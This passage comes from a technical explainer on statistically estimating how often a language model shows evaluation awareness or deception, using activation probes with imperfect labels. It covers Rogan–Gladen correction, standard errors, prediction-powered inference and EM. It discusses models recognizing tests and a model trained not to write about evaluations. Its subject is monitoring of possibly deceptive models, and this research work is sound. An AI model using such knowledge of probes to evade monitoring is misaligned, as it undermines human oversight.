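We also don't know how closely the trained model resembles an ordinary one. Training it not to write about evaluations might have weakened the activity that probes built on the original model detect, in which case the probes would do better on an ordinary model. But they would do worse if the thousands of documents about recognizing evaluations made the concept unusually prominent, which is also possible. Smith and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning avoids the labelling problem, since it trains actions more directly than beliefs. Checking whether the model acquired a belief requires the same behavioural evidence as for any other model.

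Because the marker involves only one base model and one training recipe, it is most useful for comparing detection methods. A method that can't predict even this fairly conspicuous behaviour needs better evidence from elsewhere before anyone relies on it. But the auditor shouldn't apply a sensitivity and specificity measured on the marker model to a different model on a different test.

### How wrong labels change the measured error rates

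Suppose that a probe has a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.95. The calibration sample contains 500 cases with the concept and 500 without, and the labels are right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the probe's. The 500 cases labelled positive then consist of 450 real positives and 50 real negatives, and the reverse holds for the 500 labelled negative. Measured against these labels, the probe appears to have

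- a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815
- a specificity of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

In a population with a true rate of 10%, the probe flags 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5% of cases. The apparent false positive rate is also 1 − 0.865 = 13.5%, so false positives seem to account for all the flags. Solving the detection-rate equation with these figures gives an estimated rate of 0% instead of the true 10%.

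A more accurate probe would not have prevented this. Let a be the share of labelled positives that really have the concept, and b the share of labelled negatives that do. As long as the label errors are unrelated to the probe's,

apparent sensitivity = (1 − Sp) + J·a

apparent false positive rate = (1 − Sp) + J·b

The detection rate has the same form, (1 − Sp) + J·π. Solving for the rate with the apparent values therefore gives

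estimated rate = (π − b) / (a − b)

The probe's sensitivity and specificity have cancelled out. In the example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so a true rate of 10% becomes (0.1 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0. The auditor's true rate of 4% would become −7.5%, which is recognizable as an error because a rate can't be negative.

For a rare concept, mistakes among the labelled negatives distort the estimate most. If 2% of the negatives actually have the concept and all the positives are correct, the auditor's estimate is (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 2.0%, which is about half the true rate of 4%. If all the negatives are correct but 20% of the positives are wrong, the estimate is 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the negatives first, by looking for ordinary conversations that the model might have taken for tests.

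The estimate also depends on how the auditor draws the calibration sample. Suppose the auditor draws it at random from the 1,000 transcripts instead of balancing it. With labels that are right 90% of the time, 36 of the 40 real cases and 96 of the other 960 transcripts would receive a positive label. Then a is 36/132 and b is 4/868, and the estimate is 13.2%, which is the share of transcripts labeled positive. This is more than three times the true rate of 4%, whereas labels of the same accuracy give an impossibly low estimate when the sample is balanced.

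Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated the same problem and found that imperfect labels make a classifier's apparent sensitivity and specificity depend on how common the concept is, which they shouldn't. Among 1,000 cases of which 10% were positive, labels that were right 90% of the time lowered apparent sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50 but barely changed specificity (0.79 instead of 0.80). *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, a study of tests for campylobacter infection in 623 patient samples, found a similar problem in real data. Using bacterial culture as the reference made the other tests look less sensitive and less specific than they were. Culture had missed some infections, and tests that detected them were counted as giving false positives.

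### Errors that the probe and the labels share

Independent label errors make a probe look worse because each one turns a correct reading into an apparent mistake. But if the probe makes the same error as the label, the case counts as a success. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains that the apparent true positives include both the cases that both tests correctly called positive and those that both falsely called positive.

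Suppose instead that the errors in the example above overlap as much as possible. The labels miss the same 50 positive cases as the probe, and the 50 negatives they wrongly mark as positive include all 25 of the probe's false positives. The probe then flags 475 of the 500 labelled positives and none of the labelled negatives.

| Labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Estimate when the true rate is 10% |
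|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time, shared errors | 0.95 | 1.00 | 14.2% |

With shared errors, the estimate is further from the truth than the raw detection rate of 13.5%. The probe seems to produce no false positives, so the estimate subtracts nothing for them.

Foody shows that shared errors can make even a worthless classifier look useful. One simulated classifier did no better than chance, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and 30% of the labels were wrong in ways that matched its mistakes. In a balanced sample, its sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 0.80. When the errors overlap less, the estimates can be too high or too low, because independent errors lower them.

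Probes and reference labels are at serious risk of sharing errors because researchers often build and test probes with the same kind of label. A probe trained to separate benchmarks from real conversations may learn to recognize benchmark formatting. It may then flag a formatted question that the model took for ordinary homework, and reference labels based on where the question came from will contain the same mistake. A probe trained on transcripts in which the model mentions a test may miss cases where the model represents a test without mentioning it, and reference labels based on mentions will miss them too. Mallen and Belrose describe a similar danger when people label the training data. The probe may learn to report what a human labeller would say instead of what the model knows.

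The auditor should therefore look for labels whose mistakes have a different cause from the probe's. For example, a probe built from contrasting system prompts is better tested on remarks that a model made unprompted than on more system prompts of the same kind. Keeping only the cases on which several sources of labels agree removes many wrong labels, but it also tends to leave the most obvious tests and the most obviously ordinary conversations, on which almost any probe does well.

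A safer course is to measure the probe's sensitivity and specificity against each source of labels separately and compare the corrected rates. In the table, the two sets of labels are equally accurate, but switching from one to the other changes the estimate from 0% to 14.2%. If the auditor's own sources give estimates that far apart and the auditor has no good reason to prefer one, the remaining options are methods that don't require a trusted label.

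## Correcting the rate with sensitivity and specificity

Once a calibration sample with trustworthy labels has given the auditor the probe's sensitivity and specificity, the detection-rate equation has only one unknown left. Solving p = (1 − Sp) + J·π for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the running example, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. Subtracting the 5% floor from the detection rate leaves 3%, and dividing by J scales this up to the true rate.

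Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the formula to correct it. More recently, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models that grade other models' answers. These judges' raw scores have the same problem as a raw detection rate.

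The formula would give the true rate if p, Se and Sp were exact, but an auditor has only estimates of them. The calculations below show how much uncertainty this causes when the reference labels are correct and the error rates are the same in the calibration sample and the target population.

### The standard error

The auditor estimates p from n target cases, specificity from m0 negative calibration cases and sensitivity from m1 positive ones. To find out how errors in these estimates affect π, we need the slope of π with respect to each of them. For specificity, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the slope is

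[J − (p + Sp − 1)] / J² = (1 − π) / J

The same calculation gives 1/J for the detection rate and −π/J for sensitivity. Each estimate is a proportion, so its variance is x(1 − x) divided by the number of cases behind it. If the target and calibration samples are independent, we can multiply each variance by its squared slope and add the results:

Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + π²Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

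Suppose that the auditor measured the error rates on 200 negative and 200 positive cases.

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (n = 1,000) | 0.0000736 | 25% |
| Specificity (m0 = 200) | 0.0002189 | 75% |
| Sensitivity (m1 = 200) | 0.0000013 | 0.4% |

The terms add up to 0.000294. Dividing by J² = 0.5625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 4% ± 4.5 points, or −0.5% to 8.5%. The corrected estimate is right, but the interval includes zero, so the auditor can't rule out that the model never represents the concept.

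An auditor who treated the measured sensitivity and specificity as exact would keep only the first term, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of 1.8% to 6.2%. This interval excludes zero, but an interval of that width would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time.

The first term is slightly too large for the auditor's definition, which covers only these 1,000 transcripts. The formula treats them as a random sample from a larger population, so it includes chance variation in how many of them contain the concept. Without that variation, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 2.3.

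### Where to spend the labels

An error in specificity changes the corrected rate more than an equal error in sensitivity, because 96% of the transcripts lack the concept. If the auditor had measured a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would have been 2.7% instead of 4%. At 0.96, it would have been 5.3%. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.80, a much larger error, would have raised the rate only to 4.6%.

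This determines which extra data are worth collecting:

- Running the probe on 10,000 transcripts instead of 1,000 lowers the standard error from 2.3 to 2.0 points.
- Doubling the positive calibration cases to 400 leaves it at 2.3.
- Raising the negative calibration cases from 200 to 1,000 lowers it to 1.5.

A medical example shows how much one validation result can change the corrected rate when there are few negatives. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected the result of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The validation data contained 221 people with HIV but only 32 without, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and about 80% of the variance came from estimating specificity. The corrected rate would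 have been 5.7% if that one person had tested negative, and about −1% if one more person without HIV had tested positive.

If the auditor can afford only 400 labels in total, the variance formula also gives the best way to divide them. The variance is smallest when

m0/m1 = [(1 − π)/π] · √[Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se))]

In the running example, the ratio of negatives to positives is about 13, which gives 372 negatives and 28 positives. This split lowers the standard error from 2.3 to 1.9 points without any extra labels.

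The auditor doesn't know π in advance, so Lee and colleagues use a version that replaces it with the detection rate:

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

This approximation assumes that both error rates are small. Here it gives a ratio of 5.75, or 341 negatives and 59 positives, because the detection rate is twice the true rate. The difference hardly matters, since the standard error is still 1.9 points. To get rough values for Se and Sp, the paper starts with a pilot of, for example, ten cases of each kind. It then adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group, so that a small pilot without errors doesn't imply a perfect judge. The paper's simulations confirm that this division gives shorter intervals than an equal split.

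Twenty-eight positives may still be too few for other purposes. The standard error on sensitivity would be about 8 percentage points, and it would be hard to notice if the probe missed a whole kind of case.

The auditor could also ignore the probe and label target cases directly. With 400 randomly chosen transcripts, the standard error would be √(0.04 × 0.96/400), or 1.0 point, which is much smaller than the corrected rate's standard error with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected rate has lower variance than direct labelling, assuming unlimited target cases and a randomly drawn calibration sample. For a probe with the auditor's error rates, their condition holds only for true rates between 12.5% and 67.5%. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although one judge did on another benchmark.

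Correction is therefore most useful when nobody can label the target cases, as often happens with probes, or when one calibration sample can be used for many target populations.

### Estimates below 0 or above 1

The corrected rate is negative whenever the detection rate is below the false positive rate, and it exceeds 1 whenever the detection rate is above the sensitivity. Neither can happen with exact values, but errors in the estimates can cause either. With the auditor's sample sizes, the corrected rate would be negative about 4% of the time if the true rate were 4%, a third of the time if it were 1%, and half the time if the concept never occurred.

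People usually replace a negative estimate with zero. This is harmless in a single report that notes the change, but it biases an average upward. If the auditor audited many tests with a true rate of 1% each and set every negative estimate to zero, the average would be about 1.5%. It is better to keep the negative estimates when averaging.

An estimate far below zero is harder to attribute to chance. If the probe had flagged only 1% of the transcripts, the corrected rate would be (0.01 − 0.05)/0.75 = −5.3%, about 2.4 standard errors below zero. More likely, the probe's specificity is higher on these transcripts than on the calibration sample. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) suggests that it may then be better not to correct the rate until someone has clarified whether the error rates apply.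 A mismatch in the other direction is harder to notice, because a false positive rate higher than the measured one gives a larger estimate that is still plausible.

### Better intervals

The standard formula works poorly when there are few errors to count. If the probe had flagged none of the 200 negative cases, the formula would treat its specificity as known to be exactly 1 and drop the largest source of uncertainty.

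Lang and Reiczigel proposed a better interval in 2014, and Lee and colleagues adopted it. The method adds about two flagged and two unflagged cases to the target sample, plus one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration sample. It then recalculates the rate and its standard error, shifts the centre of the interval slightly, and cuts off any part outside 0 to 1. For the auditor, this gives 0 to 8.2%, close to the ordinary interval, because 200 cases with ten false flags are enough for the standard formula to work reasonably well.

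Flor and colleagues compared several intervals on nearly a million simulated datasets, with true rates from 0 to 100% and sensitivities and specificities of at least 0.6. The intervals from three older methods that treat the error rates as known contained the true rate much less often than the intended 95%. So did the interval based on Rogan and Gladen's formula, even though it allows for uncertain error rates. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one came close to 95%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was below 0 or above 1 in 4% of the datasets. That share would be higher for rare concepts, since most of the simulated true rates were far from zero.

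The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution for the true rate π, usually one that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It describes sensitivity and specificity by distributions based on the calibration counts, and combines all three distributions with the number of flags. The resulting distribution for π can't extend below 0 or above 1. Flor and colleagues found that its mean was slightly more accurate than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, mainly where that estimate fell outside that range.

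The prior matters when the data provide little information. If the probe had flagged 4% of the auditor's transcripts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be −1.3%, while the Bayesian average with a flat prior would be about 1%. That 1% comes largely from ruling out negative values and isn't evidence that the concept occurs. The auditor should therefore report the whole interval.

The distribution for the true rate can also have more than one peak. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analysed a COVID-19 survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive and the measured false positive rate was 0.5%. The distribution had a second peak at zero, because nearly all the positives could have been false. A method based on slopes at a single point, like the variance formula above, can miss such a peak and understate the uncertainty.

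### Weak probes

Because the variance is divided by J², the precision of the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the probe. In the study of a model trained to mark its judgements, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.66 puts the averages of the two groups 0.58 standard deviations apart. The threshold that maximizes J is halfway between them, where sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.61 and J is about 0.23. Since 1/0.23² is about 19, the variance is about 19 times the value of the terms in the brackets.

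Those terms are larger too, because a specificity of 0.61 is harder to estimate precisely than one of 0.95. With the auditor's 1,000 transcripts and 400 labels, the standard error would be about 16 points. A stricter threshold with a 5% false positive rate doesn't help, because J falls to 0.09 and the standard error rises to 17.5 points. With such a probe, the auditor can't distinguish a true rate of 4% from 0% or 30%.

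Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem with real data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They had two language models judge which of two chatbots people had preferred, and estimated the judges' error rates from a random 10% of the comparisons, roughly 40 to 50 labels each time. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the corrected win rate always contained the true value, but they were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

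The estimate is also a ratio, so when J is small, random errors in the denominator bias it. By Lee and colleagues' approximation, this bias is only −0.03 points for the auditor's probe but about −2 points for the probe with an AUROC of 0.66. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero, and collecting more data would not help.

A larger J doesn't always mean a more precise estimate, however. The three thresholds considered earlier for the auditor's probe show this:

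| Specificity | Sensitivity | J | Detection rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 13% | 2.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8% | 2.3 points |
| 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 3.2% | 1.6 points |

The first row has almost the highest J this probe can reach, but the least precise estimate. For a rare concept, avoiding false flags matters more than finding every case, because the auditor can correct for misses when the sensitivity is known precisely. But the advantage in the last row depends on measuring specificity well. A probe with a specificity of 0.99 has a 13% chance of producing no false flags on 200 negatives, so the auditor would need more negatives and one of the better intervals. The auditor should also choose the threshold and measure the error rates on different cases, or the measured rates will look too good.

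### When the true rate changes

Half of the auditor's calibration cases are positive, compared with 4% of the target transcripts. This difference doesn't bias the corrected rate, because the auditor estimates sensitivity only from the positive cases and specificity only from the negative ones. Changing the mix affects the precision of each estimate but not its expected value.

Other ways of using the same labels do depend on the mix. In the calibration sample, the probe flags 160 positives and 10 negatives, so 94% of its flags are correct. Of the 230 cases it doesn't flag, 40 (17%) have the concept. Applying these percentages to the 80 flagged and 920 unflagged transcripts would give an estimate of about 75 + 160 = 235 cases, or 23.5%. Another method subtracts the detection rate from the true rate in the calibration sample and adds the difference to the detection rate in the target sample,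 which gives 8% + (50% − 42.5%) = 15.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested all of these methods in a simulation. Their judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true rate in the target data was always 50%. They varied the true rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75% and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was unbiased in every setting, while the alternatives were biased whenever the two true rates differed. The simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, so these results assume stable error rates and are not evidence of how often they are stable in practice.

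If they are stable, an auditor can use one calibration sample for several tests of the same model. Suppose that the probe flags 11% of transcripts from a second test of 1,000 transcripts, which corresponds to a true rate of 8%. The estimated difference between the tests is

(0.11 − 0.08) / 0.75 = 4 points

Specificity cancels out of the numerator, so uncertainty about it hardly affects the difference. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so it is reasonably clear that the second rate is higher, even though the first test's interval reaches zero. With a separate calibration sample for each test, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the difference could easily be chance.

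Correcting each rate separately can make a comparison worse. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to rank six chatbots and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. Over 100 random splits of the data, the raw scores matched the human ranking exactly 86 times and the corrected scores only 46 times, because the raw ranking was already good and the correction added noise. When they increased the share of data used for calibration from 10% to 40%, the corrected scores matched it 75 times and the raw scores 61 times. For two weaker judges, whose raw scores rarely or never matched the human ranking, correction helped even with only 10% of the data used for calibration.

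The method also extends to more than two categories. An auditor could use it to separate "judges it to be a test", "judges it to be ordinary use" and "no judgement". The probe must then give one of three verdicts, and Se and Sp are replaced by a table of how often each true category receives each verdict. Treating this table as a matrix and applying its inverse to the shares of verdicts gives estimated shares of the true categories. Lee and colleagues show that this works in a simulation with six categories, but warn that each category needs enough calibration cases for a stable estimate.

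### Deception probes and other rare concepts

Deception is probably harder to count than evaluation awareness, because we hope it is much rarer. A deception probe checks a model's activations for signs that the model is misleading its user. Tillman and Mossing (2025) note in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that such probes performed strongly, often better than methods that don't use the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues' probes were much less consistent.

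Take an optimistic case, in which someone sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate and the probe still catches 95% of deceptive responses. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 responses would give these results:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Probe does not flag | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

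About 91% of the flags are false, and the detection rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. This makes the probe much harder to use for estimating a rate than for monitoring. It may still be useful for monitoring, since a reviewer who reads the flagged responses, about 1% of the total, would see nearly all the deceptive ones.

With exact error rates, the formula gives the true rate, (0.01094 − 0.01)/0.94 = 0.1%. But if the false positive rate on these responses were 1.1% and the auditor still used 1%, the estimate would double to about 0.2%. If the false positive rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be almost exactly zero. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate therefore shifts the estimate by about as much as the true rate itself.

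Setting a threshold "at 1%" is much less precise than this. Suppose the auditor scores 1,000 honest responses and sets the threshold to flag the ten with the highest scores. The false positive rate on that sample is 1% by construction, but on new responses of the same kind it could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, whatever the distribution of scores.

Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 1,000 negative cases would leave a standard error of at least 0.33 percentage points on a true rate of 0.1%. Reducing the error to 0.05 points, which is still half the true rate, would take about 45,000 negatives and unlimited target responses. All of the negatives would need correct labels, because if 0.1% of them were really deceptive, the estimate would fall to zero.

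A stricter threshold would help, as it did in the running example, but only if the auditor could show that false flags were rare enough. For most flags to be correct at this true rate, the false positive rate must be below 0.095%. To show this with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 3,150 honest responses with no false flags, and more if the sensitivity at that threshold were below 0.95.

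An upper limit is much easier to get because it requires an estimate of sensitivity but not of specificity. The true positives can't outnumber the flags, so Se·π can't exceed p, and π can't exceed p/Se. For the deception probe, that limit is 0.0109/0.95 = 1.15%, ignoring sampling error. The auditor could therefore report that at most about 1.2% of responses are deceptive without knowing how many of the 1,094 flags are false.

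## Combining probe readings with a labelled sample from the target population

An auditor who can label some of the target transcripts does not need error rates from a separate calibration sample. As calculated earlier, 400 random target labels alone give a standard error of 1.0 point, compared with 2.3 points for the corrected rate. The probe can still make the estimate from these labels more precise, because it can be run on thousands of unlabelled transcripts.

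Suppose the auditor now has 10,000 transcripts from the same test, labels a random 500 of them and runs the probe on all of them. The labelled transcripts look like this:

| | Positive label | Negative label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Probe does not flag | 4 | 454 | 458 |
| Total | 21 | 479 | 500 |

The probe also flags 760 of the other 9,500 transcripts, or 8.0%. Without the probe, the auditor would estimate a rate of 21/500 = 4.2%, with a standard error of √(0.042 × 0.958/500) = 0.90 percentage points.

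### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the labelled cases to measure how far the probe's rate is from the labelled rate, and then removes that error from the probe's rate on the unlabelled cases:

1. On the 9,500 unlabelled transcripts, the detection rate is 8.0%.
2. On the 500 labelled ones, the detection rate is 8.4% and 4.2% have a positive label, so the probe's rate is 4.2 points too high.
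3. Subtracting this error gives 8.0% − 4.2% = 3.8%.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator" (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*).

The 3.8% estimate has a standard error of 1.10 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the labels alone. The 4.2-point error in step 2 is an average over only 500 transcripts. The probe and the label disagree on 29 of them, while only 21 have a positive label, so the average error is harder to estimate than the rate itself.

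Song and colleagues show that, when only a small share of the cases have labels, PPI has a smaller variance than the labels alone only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the labels. For a yes-or-no probe, this means that the share of positives must be more than 50 percentage points higher among flagged cases than among unflagged cases. Here the shares are 17/42 = 40% and 4/458 = 0.9%, a difference of only about 40 points. PPI in this form does worse than the labels alone whenever most flags are false, as they usually are for a rare concept.

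### PPI++ and the weight on the probe

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = y + λ(p_U − p_L)

Here y is the share of labelled cases with a positive label, p_L is the detection rate among the labelled cases, and p_U is the detection rate among the unlabelled ones. The estimate uses only the labels when λ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ = 1.

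The term in brackets measures whether the labelled sample happens to contain too many or too few flagged transcripts. The auditor's sample has slightly too many (8.4% instead of 8.0%), so it probably also has slightly too many positives. Each surplus flag is worth about 0.405 − 0.009 = 0.396 surplus positives. The best weight is this difference multiplied by the unlabelled share of the transcripts:

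λ = (17/42 − 4/458) × 9,500/10,000 ≈ 0.38

The estimate is then 4.2% + 0.38 × (8.0% − 8.4%) = 4.05%. For n labelled and N unlabelled cases, its variance is

y(1 − y)/n + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λC/n

where p is the detection rate and C is the covariance between flags and labels, 17/500 − 0.042 × 0.084 = 0.030. This gives a standard error of 0.76 points. To get the same precision from labels alone, the auditor would need about 700 of them instead of 500.

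Running the probe on a million more transcripts would lower the standard error only to 0.75 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, because the probe's flags explain only about 30% of the variance in the labels.

### Why a bad probe does not bias the estimate

If the auditor chooses the 500 transcripts at random, the expected detection rate is the same in the labelled and unlabelled groups. The expected value of p_U − p_L is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any fixed λ still gives zero. This is true even if the probe flags transcripts by coin toss or responds only to multiple-choice formatting. The expected value of y is the true share of positive labels, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the probe's sensitivity and specificity are. (Estimating λ from the same labels introduces a small bias, which disappears in large samples.)

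The guarantee applies to the rate of positive labels, which can differ from how often the model represents the concept. In the earlier example of a random sample whose labels were right 90% of the time, 13.2% of transcripts had a positive label, although the true rate was 4%. Both PPI and PPI++ would estimate 13.2%.

In PPI++, a useless probe does no harm because the best weight for its readings shrinks towards zero as Youden's J does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, contrasts this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, whose errors grow as J shrinks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.66 gave a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the auditor corrected the rate with 400 labels. In PPI++, such a probe would lower the labelled sample's standard error by less than 1%.

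Because the weight has to be estimated, however, PPI++ can do worse than labels alone. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that PPI++ does better only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The auditor's probe has a correlation of 0.55, well above the threshold of about 0.045 for 500 labels. The probe with an AUROC of 0.66 has a correlation of about 0.09 at a true rate of 4%. If this result carries over to yes-or-no data, using that probe with fewer than about 120 labels would make the estimate slightly worse.

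A labelled sample also helps when the detector never fires. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the automated judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate can't be above zero in that case. With a random labelled sample, p_U and p_L would both be zero, and the estimate would be the share of defects among the labelled cases.

### Choosing the cases to label

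The guarantee fails if the labelled transcripts differ systematically from the rest. This can happen even after a properly random draw if the auditor sets aside every transcript that is hard to label. The remaining sample then contains too many obvious cases, which also biases the estimate from labels alone. Song and colleagues consider random labelling largely untestable from the data, so the study's design has to ensure it.

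Their second condition is that nobody used the labelled cases to build the probe. As with sensitivity and specificity, if the auditor trained the probe or chose its threshold on the same 500 transcripts, its measured error will be too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. When they did it with house-price data, their intervals contained the true value too rarely. An auditor who has no other labels can divide the 500 transcripts into, say, five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four.

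Random labelling doesn't require giving every transcript the same chance. Song and colleagues describe variants that allow the chance to differ between cases, as long as it is known and never zero. The auditor could label 150 random flagged transcripts and 350 random unflagged ones, then weight the results:

estimate = 0.08 × (share of positives among flagged) + 0.92 × (share among unflagged)

With the shares in the example, the standard error for the same 500 labels falls from 0.76 to about 0.57 percentage points. Flagged transcripts are worth labelling more often because it is less certain that the probe is right about them. But the auditor would expect only three positives among the 350 unflagged transcripts, so the usual confidence interval would be rough.

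When a concept is very rare, the main difficulty is estimating how many cases the probe misses. In the deception example, the probe flagged 1,094 of 100,000 responses, and one response in a thousand was deceptive. Labelling 200 random flagged responses would turn up about 17 deceptive ones, which implies that flagged deceptive responses make up about 0.095% of the total, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. This gives a useful lower limit on the true rate. But if the auditor also labelled 1,000 unflagged responses and found no deception, they could only rule out a rate above about 0.3% among unflagged responses, which is three times the true overall rate.

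### How these methods relate to Rogan–Gladen

Two methods that failed earlier, when half of the calibration cases were positive, work here. One of them added the calibration sample's labelled rate minus its detection rate to the target detection rate, and gave 15.5%. That is PPI applied to a calibration sample that isn't a random sample of the target. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from elsewhere, the weight has to be 1/J. With the auditor's balanced calibration sample, this gives

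50% + (1/0.75) × (8% − 42.5%) = 4%

which is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A weight of 1/J removes the bias only if the error rates are stable, and it becomes very large for a weak probe. With a random target sample, the auditor can use a small weight because there is no bias to remove.

The second method multiplied the target counts by the shares of positives among flagged and unflagged calibration cases, and gave 23.5%. In the new sample, those shares are 17/42 and 4/458. The probe flags 802 of the 10,000 transcripts in total, so the estimate is

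(802 × 17/42 + 9,198 × 4/458) / 10,000 = 4.05%

This estimator is the same as PPI++. Chen and colleagues derive it from the efficient influence function, which gives the smallest variance that any regular estimator can achieve in large samples. In general, the estimator replaces each verdict with the expected label for that verdict, averages over all cases, and adds the average remaining error on the labelled cases. For yes-or-no labels and verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that it has the same large-sample variance as PPI++ with the best weight, and as a joint maximum-likelihood fit of π, Se and Sp.

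### Using scores instead of flags

A threshold discards information because a score barely above it and a score far above it produce the same flag. If the shapes of the bell curves assumed earlier for the auditor's probe are known, the full scores of 1,000 transcripts would give a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 points for flags at a 5% false positive rate.

The simplest way to use scores is to convert them to calibrated probabilities and average them. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the transcripts given 0.3 have the concept. Raw probe scores aren't calibrated, so the auditor has to use labelled cases to fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. The average is correct if a given score implies the same chance of the concept in the target population as in the labelled one.

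A change in the true rate normally breaks this assumption. If the concept becomes rarer and the probe's error rates stay the same, a larger share of high scores are false alarms, so each score should correspond to a lower probability of the concept being present. The 23.5% estimate comes from averaging with only two possible scores, flagged and unflagged, after calibration on a sample that was half positive.

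Expectation–maximization, or EM, adjusts the probabilities to the new rate and estimates that rate at the same time. Let f be a transcript's calibrated probability, ω the share of positives in the labelled data, and θ the current estimate for the target. The method starts with θ = ω and repeats two steps:

1. Replace each f with (θ/ω)f / [(θ/ω)f + ((1 − θ)/(1 − ω))(1 − f)].
2. Average the new probabilities to get the next θ.

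Each round starts from the original f. In the auditor's balanced calibration sample, ω is 0.5, and f is 160/170 = 0.94 for a flagged transcript and 40/230 = 0.17 for an unflagged one. With 8% of the target flagged, the estimates are 50%, 23.5%, 12.2%, 8.2% and 6.4%, eventually settling at 4%. EM arrives at the Rogan–Gladen estimate when there are only two possible scores, but it can be more precise with a full range of scores.

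*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) sets out which kind of change each method suits. Averaging suits *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the concept for a given input does not. EM and Rogan–Gladen suit *prevalence shift*, where the concept becomes more or less common but cases with it and cases without it each look the same as before. An auditor who moves from one safety test to another may face both changes at once, and then none of these methods is reliable without labels from the target population.

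EM also depends on good initial calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that relies on it less. The method accepts the most confident predictions first, then works through the less confident ones, updating the estimated rate after each. It consistently beat EM on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it assumes a fairly accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and probes for evaluation awareness are often not that accurate.

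With a random labelled sample from the target population, the auditor can use scores without relying on their calibration. The efficient-influence-function estimator works with any curve from scores to probabilities, because it corrects the result using the average remaining error on the labelled cases. A bad curve makes the estimate less precise but causes little or no bias. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the scores could remove up to about 47% of the variance of the labels-only estimate, compared with about 30% for flags. With only 21 positives to fit the curve, the actual gain would probably be smaller.

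### Comparisons of the estimators

Chen and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen labels and an imperfect judge, ordinary PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen, and well-tuned PPI++ a smaller one still. The auditor's 500 labels follow this order:

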